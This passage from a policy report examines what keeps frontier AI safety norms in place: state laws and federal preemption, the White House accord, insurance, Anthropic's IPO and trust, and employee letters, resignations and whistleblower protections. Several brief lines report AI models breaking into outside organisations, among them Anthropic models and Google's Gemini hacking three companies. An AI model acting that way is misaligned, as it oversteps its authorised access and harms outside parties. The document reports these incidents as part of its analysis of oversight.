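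Political pressure can work without that power. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans. After it passed a House committee without dissent, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to introduce it again.

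In Congress, supporters of preemption have lowered their demands. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June 2026 that cut the ten-year ban to three years. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Fiefia as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

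In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed preempting only state laws weaker than the federal one. If the federal law required companies to report an incident within ten days, for example, it would override a state's 15-day deadline but leave a three-day deadline in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of the month.

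By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding the state laws on frontier AI. California's law was in force, and New York's and Illinois's were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Technology companies have a reasonable argument for a single national law, since conflicting definitions and deadlines would add expense without making anyone safer. That argument is weaker for frontier AI now because the three states' laws are so similar, but it will become stronger if other states choose different rules.

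Anthropic's position on whether federal law should override state AI laws has shifted. A draft federal bill it had been circulating in Congress, which leaked in October, would have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to rewrite the section after safety advocates objected. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agreed, and would let a federal law override state rules only on the specific matters it covers.

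### The White House accord and the federal bills

While states were passing binding laws, the Trump administration returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised four layers of control:

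- internal controls that monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor who checks them independently;
- a committee of independent board members who review the audits and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties or other formal enforcement mechanism, the same basic weakness as the commitments of 2023. It does ask for outside auditors. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will soon be able to ask whether each company has an auditor, but they may never learn what the auditor found.

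The FRONTIER Act would go much further by requiring independent audits and incident reports and letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic's leaked draft would have required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court first. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI also criticised the draft for not requiring evaluators to be licensed. He expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

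Other bills are even stricter. One that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a federal safety agency.

The Democrats won both houses but will not have enough votes to pass such laws over a presidential veto. That takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, and the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Until January 2029, when Trump's term ends, a federal law will need his agreement or a substantial number of Republican votes.

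### How long laws usually last

*Persistence in Policy*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, uses close referendums in American states to test how long policies last. Policies that pass easily may last because they are popular. But a measure that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably about as popular as one that wins 49.5%, so a later difference between measures that barely passed and those that barely failed is likely to result from the outcome of the vote.

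He found that passing a measure raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. For example, if 30 of every 100 narrowly rejected policies were in force by then because of a later decision, more than 70 of every 100 narrowly approved ones would be.

If this effect began near 100 points and fell to 40 over 20 years, it would have faded at a rate of about 0.046 a year, far more slowly than the 0.5 a year in the earlier example of a short-lived safety practice. On this evidence, a safety advocate who helps a close vote succeed can make a difference for decades.

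Freitas-Groff's finding should apply better to state laws on AI than to company policies or executive orders, which one person or company can change. He found similar persistence in laws that legislatures had passed, so his use of referendums is not a serious objection. A bigger problem is that he attributes much of the persistence to people paying less attention to a question and no longer arguing about it once a vote has settled it, whereas AI is attracting more attention. In one exit poll in November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Companies, states and the federal government all have reasons to reopen the question.

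Most state policies also face less risk than SB 53 of being overridden by Congress. A policy can stay in force for decades but stop achieving much. Even if SB 53 lasts as long as a typical law in the study, California can enforce only the framework each company chooses to write.

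## What customers, insurers and shareholders demand

State laws mostly let frontier developers set their own safety standards. Customers, insurers and shareholders could demand more, because developers need their money or insurance. These groups have good reason to do so when an accident would harm them, but much less when it would mainly harm other people.

### What buyers can check

Customers notice unreliable answers much sooner than they notice that a developer hasn't tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. A business also suffers directly if the developer leaks its data or an outsider tricks the model into sending files to the wrong person, but the business can only partly check how well it is protected against either.

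| Practice | Whom it mainly protects | Whether a buyer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Making answers reliable | Buyer | Yes, by using the model |
| Keeping customers' data secure | Buyer | Partly, through audits and contracts |
| Stopping outsiders from hijacking a buyer's model | Buyer | Partly, through testing |
| Refusing to help buyers harm others | Public | Partly, but some buyers want fewer refusals |
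| Testing for catastrophic abilities | Public | Rarely |

The practices that protect buyers should therefore last without a law, but those that protect the public may not, even if they are just as valuable. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $50 million a year, or $5,000 for each of its 10,000 business customers.

- If it cuts each customer's yearly risk of losing $1 million from 2% to 1%, it is worth $10,000 to each of them, and they will pay for it.
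- If it cuts the yearly risk of a $100 billion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%, a customer that would bear a millionth of the damage gains only $100, and will not pay $5,000.

Each safeguard would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, but the developer can recover the cost of only the one that protects customers.

Before signing a contract, large buyers can ask a developer about its security or require a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI risks. An auditor checks that the organisation has suitable procedures, not that any particular model is safe. Compulsory certification in the chemical industry had no statistically significant effect on accidents, so a certificate alone is weak evidence that a developer prevents accidents.

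Amodei has argued that safety attracts customers. He said businesses want models that people can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He was selling such models, so his claim needs independent support. Even if he is right, customers who want a controllable model may only want one that follows their own instructions, which does not protect anyone else.

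Some customers have enough power to demand more. Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can stop spending at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Revenue for the period was $33.2 billion, so the five spent an average of about $1.7 billion each. Losing one would cost Anthropic far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

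Customers seem to use this power mainly to get better products. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, according to figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Mowshowitz links the slowdown to models that users disliked, a strong rival model from OpenAI and problems with how one Claude model retained data. Anthropic also disclosed in the third quarter that its models had broken into three outside organisations, but he does not list this as a reason.

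### Customers and the military dispute

Anthropic's refusal to drop two limits on military use gave customers a well-publicised reason to support or leave the company. Its revenue still rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the government blacklisted it, to $11.6 billion in the second. This growth is poor evidence that customers approved of its stand, because demand for its coding tools was already rising quickly and a court had suspended many of the government's measures before the second quarter began.

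These totals combine consumers with businesses, so they do not measure how many people subscribed or cancelled because of the dispute. Consumers would have to act in large numbers to match the influence of business buyers. If a subscription costs $20 a month, about 42,000 people would have to cancel for a year to cost Anthropic as much as losing one customer that spends $10 million. Rijo reports that Anthropic has about 250 customers that spend more than that.

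Business customers may also discourage a company from keeping a norm. Many worried about the government's supply chain label. A customer can agree with a supplier's principles and still avoid the supplier for fear of losing government work.

### How insurers could enforce a norm

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, even if the victims are strangers to the developer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists several ways insurers can influence the companies they cover:

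- They can charge safer companies lower premiums.
- They can make a company pay part of each loss itself.
- They can inspect the company and refuse cover unless it follows certain safety practices.
- They can investigate claims and refuse to pay if the company broke the terms.

Insurers can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter regulation. But a company has less reason to be careful once someone else pays for its accidents, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

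Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of harm to outsiders. It could pay at most $2 billion before going bankrupt. A safeguard that costs $40 million a year would halve the chance.

| Insurance | Yearly saving to the developer from the safeguard | Does it pay for the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | No |
| Full cover, premium based on the developer's own risk | $50 million | Yes |
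| Full cover, same premium for every developer | Nothing | No |

Without insurance, the developer ignores the $8 billion of harm it could not pay for. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Full cover corrects this if the insurer can measure the developer's risk and adjust the premium to match. If the insurer charges everyone the same, the developer has even less reason to buy the safeguard than it did without insurance.

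But the developer would not choose full cover voluntarily. Even with the safeguard, a fair premium would be $50 million, bringing the total cost to $90 million a year. Without insurance or the safeguard, the developer's expected loss is only $20 million. This is one reason a government might have to make insurance compulsory.

A rich developer has more to lose from an accident. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to figures that Mowshowitz quotes. It could pay for a $10 billion accident, so it has its own reason to prevent one, but it could not cover the damage from a catastrophe that ran into trillions of dollars.

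### Where insurance fails

Critics of regulation by insurance have found cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper or hide information to avoid liability. An insurer competing for a few large AI developers could be tempted to do the same.

Rare accidents are also hard to price. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident is 1%, a fair premium is $100 million, but if the chance is 0.1%, the fair premium is $10 million. Suppose an insurer has watched five developers for four years without seeing an accident. The chance of seeing no accidents is 82% at the higher risk and 98% at the lower one, so the record is weak evidence of which premium is right. The insurer would have to rely on inspections and tests, including capability tests that may already be out of date.

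Trout thinks insurance could still help most with catastrophes that harm third parties, because customers put so little pressure on companies to prevent them. He proposes a law that would require developers to insure against catastrophic risks and encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the companies it insures. A mutual would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, much as nuclear operators came to depend on one another after Three Mile Island. He would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer could use one to meet the requirement while keeping the risk itself.

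Ordinary policies usually exclude these catastrophic risks, and Trout thinks a specialised insurer is unlikely to form without government action. Until one does, insurers have little reason to check whether developers test for catastrophic abilities. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which may benefit if insurance becomes compulsory, though it did not fund the paper.

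### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

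That purpose is broad enough to justify many decisions. The version in Anthropic's 2021 charter was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as Willison (2026) found in documents another researcher had obtained from the state of Delaware. Neither version includes a way to measure success.

Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company through the trust's share. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as the main innovation in a legal design meant to commit the company to safety while still letting investors make a profit. The trust's powers over the seven-member board are more limited than they may appear:

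- The trust elects three directors by itself.
- Shareholders elect three more. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, so they can decide these elections.
- The trust nominates the seventh director, but a committee that the founders will probably control must agree to the appointment or removal.

Anthropic counts the seventh director as one of the trust's, which gives the trust a majority on paper. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis points out that the trust cannot make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

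Public shareholders have even less power, because they can't vote out Anthropic's founders for spending too much or too little on safety. The founders keep their special share until about three years after the number still at the company falls below three. For now, Anthropic's safety norms depend more on its founders' views than on those of public shareholders.

The founders still need money. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, or 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. It must make many of these payments whether or not it uses the computers. Anthropic could therefore become unable to afford a long halt in sales, even if every shareholder supported it.

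### How investors reacted to caution

In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because it was a public benefit corporation. Demand was strong enough that Anthropic sold the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Nobody can know what the price would have been under an ordinary corporate structure, but Anthropic's did not prevent it from raising a record amount.

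The offer price is also the better evidence of how investors took the training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing, so investors could take it into account before they paid more than the planned price. Forced buying by index funds makes the rise in the shares on 30 November harder to interpret. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that the shares were up 8% at $99 during the day, so they must have started at about $92, below their first-day close.

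The delay probably cost Anthropic too little to test investors' patience. Even if the company had also stopped selling its existing models for six weeks, it would have lost about $7.8 billion in revenue at the third-quarter rate, or 0.5% of its $1.5 trillion value at the offer price. The Nasdaq composite index fell by more than 2% on the day of the listing. Investors would have more reason to object if a rival used the delay to take Anthropic's customers.

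### Pressure for profit and pressure to disclose

Critics expect the listing to weaken Anthropic's restraint. Safety advocates called the IPO a "reckless attempt to amass power" in an open letter that week, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly. She asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will loosen their safeguards to compete with Chinese models that refuse fewer requests.

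Critics also point to Google, which used the motto "Don't be evil" in its 2004 prospectus but later paid a $22.5 million penalty in a privacy case. That motto was not legally binding, whereas Anthropic's public purpose is part of its charter. Gadinis illustrates the difference with Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. Twitter's directors had to accept his high offer even if they doubted that he would run the site fairly, but the directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the public's interests. The charter therefore protects directors who choose caution but does not require them to do so.

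Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe, adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he thought the money raised would make this easier. A company with large reserves can survive a longer delay, but Anthropic's spending commitments offset much of that advantage.

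Others expect disclosure and liability to strengthen safety. Gadinis thinks investors' questions will bring out much more information, and that this could be as powerful as Anthropic's formal structure. Some early evidence supports his view. Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing on 2 November that it might "imminently meet" its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

Investors also have a financial reason to care about some safety problems. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), argues that model misbehaviour matters to them because it could stop Anthropic from growing. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic acknowledges an accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's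 reputation. This gives its shareholders a reason to support common standards, but each developer would still prefer to leave the work of meeting them to its rivals.

Anthropic devoted 93 of its IPO filing's 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. Listing risks doesn't reduce them, and a long list makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company hid something. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu objects that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety may not keep up. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

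Lawsuits could make developers pay for harm to people who are neither customers nor investors. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. If such a claim succeeded, developers would have a financial reason to act before a disaster. The claim may be hard to win, because courts usually award damages for harm that has already happened.

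A stock market listing does not guarantee prompt disclosure either. Google's parent company has been listed for more than 20 years, but Google revealed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, KTVU reports. Anthropic was still private when it reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed similar break-ins in July. Securities law exists to protect investors, so a company worth trillions may not have to report a safety failure that is too small to affect its share price.

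## Employees who protest, resign or change companies

Employees know about safety work that customers and investors never see, and a company cannot build a frontier model without them. They can defend a safety norm in four ways:

| Action | What the company could lose | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Protesting together | Many employees at once | Most staff agree, and managers cannot replace them quickly |
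| Resigning in public | Its reputation | The person has inside knowledge, and colleagues confirm it |
| Taking a practice to a new employer | Expertise, to a rival | The new employer provides staff and computing power |
| Choosing employers by their safety record | Recruits | Applicants have several good offers and can see the practice |

### When employees have bargaining power

Suppose a company would save $40 million by dropping a safety practice, but 20 researchers would leave in protest. If replacing each researcher costs $5 million, the departures would cost the company $100 million, so it does better to keep the practice. At $1 million each, they would cost only $20 million, and the protest would probably fail.

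Leading AI researchers are scarce enough to have this power. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a small group who can demand extraordinary pay and choose among companies. Junior staff are easier to replace. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in its *State of Talent Report* (2026) that 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta, were hiring about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019.

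Even some leading researchers told Axios that they expect to lose bargaining power as AI automates more of their work. If they are right, employees will have less influence as models become more capable.

### Employee letters

Google's employees used their bargaining power for safety in 2018, when they pressured the company into leaving Project Maven. But in November 2023, OpenAI's employees used theirs against a board that included several people worried about advanced AI.

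OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Signers threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats.

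The signers were not necessarily rejecting safety, because the board had explained little about its decision. They also had money at stake in a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and two other safety-minded colleagues appear not to have signed, although Leike also called on the board to resign. The letter showed that employees could overrule a board in less than a week, but that power helps a safety norm only if most employees care about the norm.

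A much smaller group published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Its 13 signers, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked AI companies to:

- stop using contracts to prevent criticism of their safety;
- let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- allow open criticism;
- not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

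OpenAI had conceded much of the first point before the letter appeared. Under its exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo said he gave up his equity to remain free to speak. After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI promised not to take anyone's shares and released most former employees from the agreements. The press and its sources therefore deserve most of the credit for the change. In October 2024, Anthropic also promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, not to use such agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns.

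"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had far more signers. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development across the industry, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. A copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

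Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. Unlike Google's employees in 2018, these employees were therefore not challenging their managers, though nearly a quarter still withheld their names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, complained that the letter understated the risk. Mowshowitz replied that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signers.

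Within two months, Dario Amodei and Altman had both argued for a slower pace, and the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is useful but cannot slow development, and President Trump rejected a significant slowdown. The letter's effect is also hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had admitted a week before the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the attack had rattled Altman.

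### Public resignations

A resignation can attract more attention than a petition because the person gives something up. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research into training AI models there and, before that, at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

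Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic confirmed parts of Coxon's account. Their support made it harder to dismiss him as one unhappy employee. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

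*AISN #81*, a safety newsletter, reports that public attention to AI risk rose sharply in the following days (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Amodei published his call for a slower pace that week. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already paused some training before Coxon resigned, so he probably influenced the public debate more than the companies' practices.

Alex Turner's resignation from Google DeepMind in July 2026 had less visible effect. He objected that the company's new Pentagon deal lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that before resigning he had gathered support from more than 250 employees for a petition and sent managers a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and the use of AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replies that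 these commitments are not binding.

Employees can resign from a company only once, and afterwards they have no vote in its meetings and no access to its new models. Those who stay can keep objecting, but only if the company tolerates it.

### Taking a practice to a new employer

Seven former OpenAI employees took their ideas about safety to a new company, Anthropic, which they founded in 2021. They controlled its budget and could build safety practices into it from the start. OpenAI later adopted a framework similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Founding Anthropic also added another strong competitor in AI development.

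Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, soon after resigning from OpenAI, and helped lead a team that continued the kind of research he had done on Superalignment. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team after he left, and it lost a critic senior enough to argue for more computing power for safety research.

Later moves were less favourable to safety. People who take safety expertise to a new company can leave again, and may then work on something else. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on alignment, joined Anthropic in August 2024 but left for the start-up Thinking Machines about six months later, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's former safety lead, also went to Thinking Machines. In summer 2026 she reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

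### Recruits and the race to the top

Amodei thinks job applicants can spread a norm without protesting. The race to the top he describes relies partly on recruits telling the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic. He says this makes those companies more interested in the practice "almost without fail", and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also expects rivals to copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. He thinks people underestimate these effects because they happen through many separate decisions.

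Amodei has an obvious interest in the claim, and he does not name the practices or the companies that copied them. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may cite a safety practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits.

Competition for applicants should also favour visible safety practices. An applicant can check whether a company publishes a safety framework, but not whether its staff spent enough time testing a model. A rival could therefore win applicants back by copying the framework without doing the work it describes.

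Independent data confirm that Anthropic attracts people from its rivals. Fortune (2025) reports that SignalFire found engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had also kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

Company size and age may explain part of this, as SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) acknowledges. Suppose one company has four times as many engineers as another, and 1% of each company's engineers move to the other every year. Four people would join the smaller company for every one who left, even if engineers had no overall preference.

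Zeki Data, a British research company, published newer figures in August 2026. It used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio had fallen to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026.

Fast growth raises these ratios, because a company that hires heavily has more arrivals for each departure. Zeki puts average annual growth in these jobs at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. At those growth rates and ratios, Anthropic would lose about seven researchers during a year for every 100 it had at the start, and OpenAI would lose about 21. Anthropic therefore still seems better at keeping people, although the growth rates cover several years and the ratios cover only one.

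These figures don't show that people moved for safety. Of the researchers who left DeepMind over 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, but 21% went to Meta, which was offering large amounts of cash. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind staff also mentioned low morale and the chance to own shares before a stock market listing. Amodei has reportedly worried that new recruits join Anthropic for the money.

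### The sorting problem

If safety-minded people do prefer one employer, they may strengthen a norm there and weaken it elsewhere. Suppose two firms each have 100 employees, 30 of them safety-minded, and a norm survives at a firm only if at least 25 such people defend it. Both firms keep the norm. Then 15 safety-minded employees move from the second firm to the first:

| | First firm | Second firm |
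|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 30, norm holds | 30, norm holds |
| After the move | 45, norm holds | 15, norm fails |

The industry still has 60 safety-minded employees, but only one firm now keeps the norm. That firm has 20 more of these employees than it needs to keep the norm, and the other firm is ten short. If only five people had moved, both firms would have kept it.

The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The people who care most about quality may be the first to leave a declining organisation, which then loses the complaints that could have improved it.

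Employees who change companies can also help preserve a safety norm by gathering at one firm. Suppose a firm needs 25 safety-minded employees to keep the norm, and two firms have 20 each. Neither would keep it, but if five of these employees moved from one firm to the other, the second firm would. This is the best argument for founding Anthropic, since a group too small to change OpenAI could set the rules at a new company. But any developer could produce a dangerous model, so one careful firm fully protects the public only if the others copy it.

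The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" suggest that AI employees have sorted themselves somewhat between companies according to their views. In a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed on the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's employees may also have signed more readily because their chief executive had, so the gap may not be due only to where people chose to work. The sorting is also far from complete, since OpenAI eventually had 394 signers, enough to matter if they acted together.

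### Whether AI research is a profession

Safety in medicine depends less on where careful people choose to work. A medical board can revoke a doctor's licence for serious misconduct, which bars the doctor from practising for any employer in that jurisdiction. A doctor whose manager demands something unsafe can therefore refuse by pointing to a rule that would also bind a replacement.

An engineer in the United States generally needs a licence to approve the plans for a bridge, and the profession's code puts public safety first. But many engineers who design products inside companies do not need a licence.

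AI researchers need no licence. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, has a code of ethics that puts the public good first, but the most it can do to a member who breaks the code is end their membership. A licensing exam for software engineers in the United States drew only 81 candidates in its first five sittings, and the organisers discontinued it in 2019.

Researchers share some norms across companies. Employees of rival companies jointly wrote the advice on keeping models' reasoning readable, and more than a thousand employees signed the same letter in July 2026. A researcher who ignores this advice may lose colleagues' respect but can still work anywhere.

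A licence could solve the sorting problem. If everyone at both firms in the example had to run a certain test or lose the right to work in the field, it would not matter where the 15 people went. But someone would first have to decide which tests to require, and AI tests become outdated quickly. A licensing board could also protect established researchers by keeping newcomers out.

Professional duty is not enough if managers can overrule the employees who act on it. The night before the Challenger disaster, engineers at the company that built the shuttle's boosters argued against launching in cold weather, but their managers overruled them.

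### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Even in a field without a professional body, a law can protect employees who report dangers. *A Right to Warn* points out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, while many AI risks involve nothing illegal. Still, whistleblowers used existing law against OpenAI in July 2024. They complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, that the company's agreements illegally discouraged employees from contacting federal authorities.

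California's SB 53 goes further by forbidding frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

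The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger by chance may not qualify. It covers reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside safety groups.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

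OpenAI later referred to a further breach of trust. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the stated reasons for the firings were probably a pretext, because OpenAI gave each researcher a different reason at simultaneous meetings. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the firings began with a leak investigation. A company can have a legitimate reason to punish leaks, but OpenAI has not published enough evidence for outsiders to judge whether the firings were justified.

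The firings could discourage other employees even if they were justified. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Employees who do not know what is allowed may avoid outside experts altogether. OpenAI said it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside experts, but clear written rules would reassure its staff more.

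Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause in place until it had independent oversight. Their letter has no legal force. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, to protect employees who report serious AI dangers.

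There is little public evidence of how often employees have used California's protections, partly because the law lets them report confidentially. The state's Attorney General must publish the first anonymised summary of their reports by 1 January 2027.
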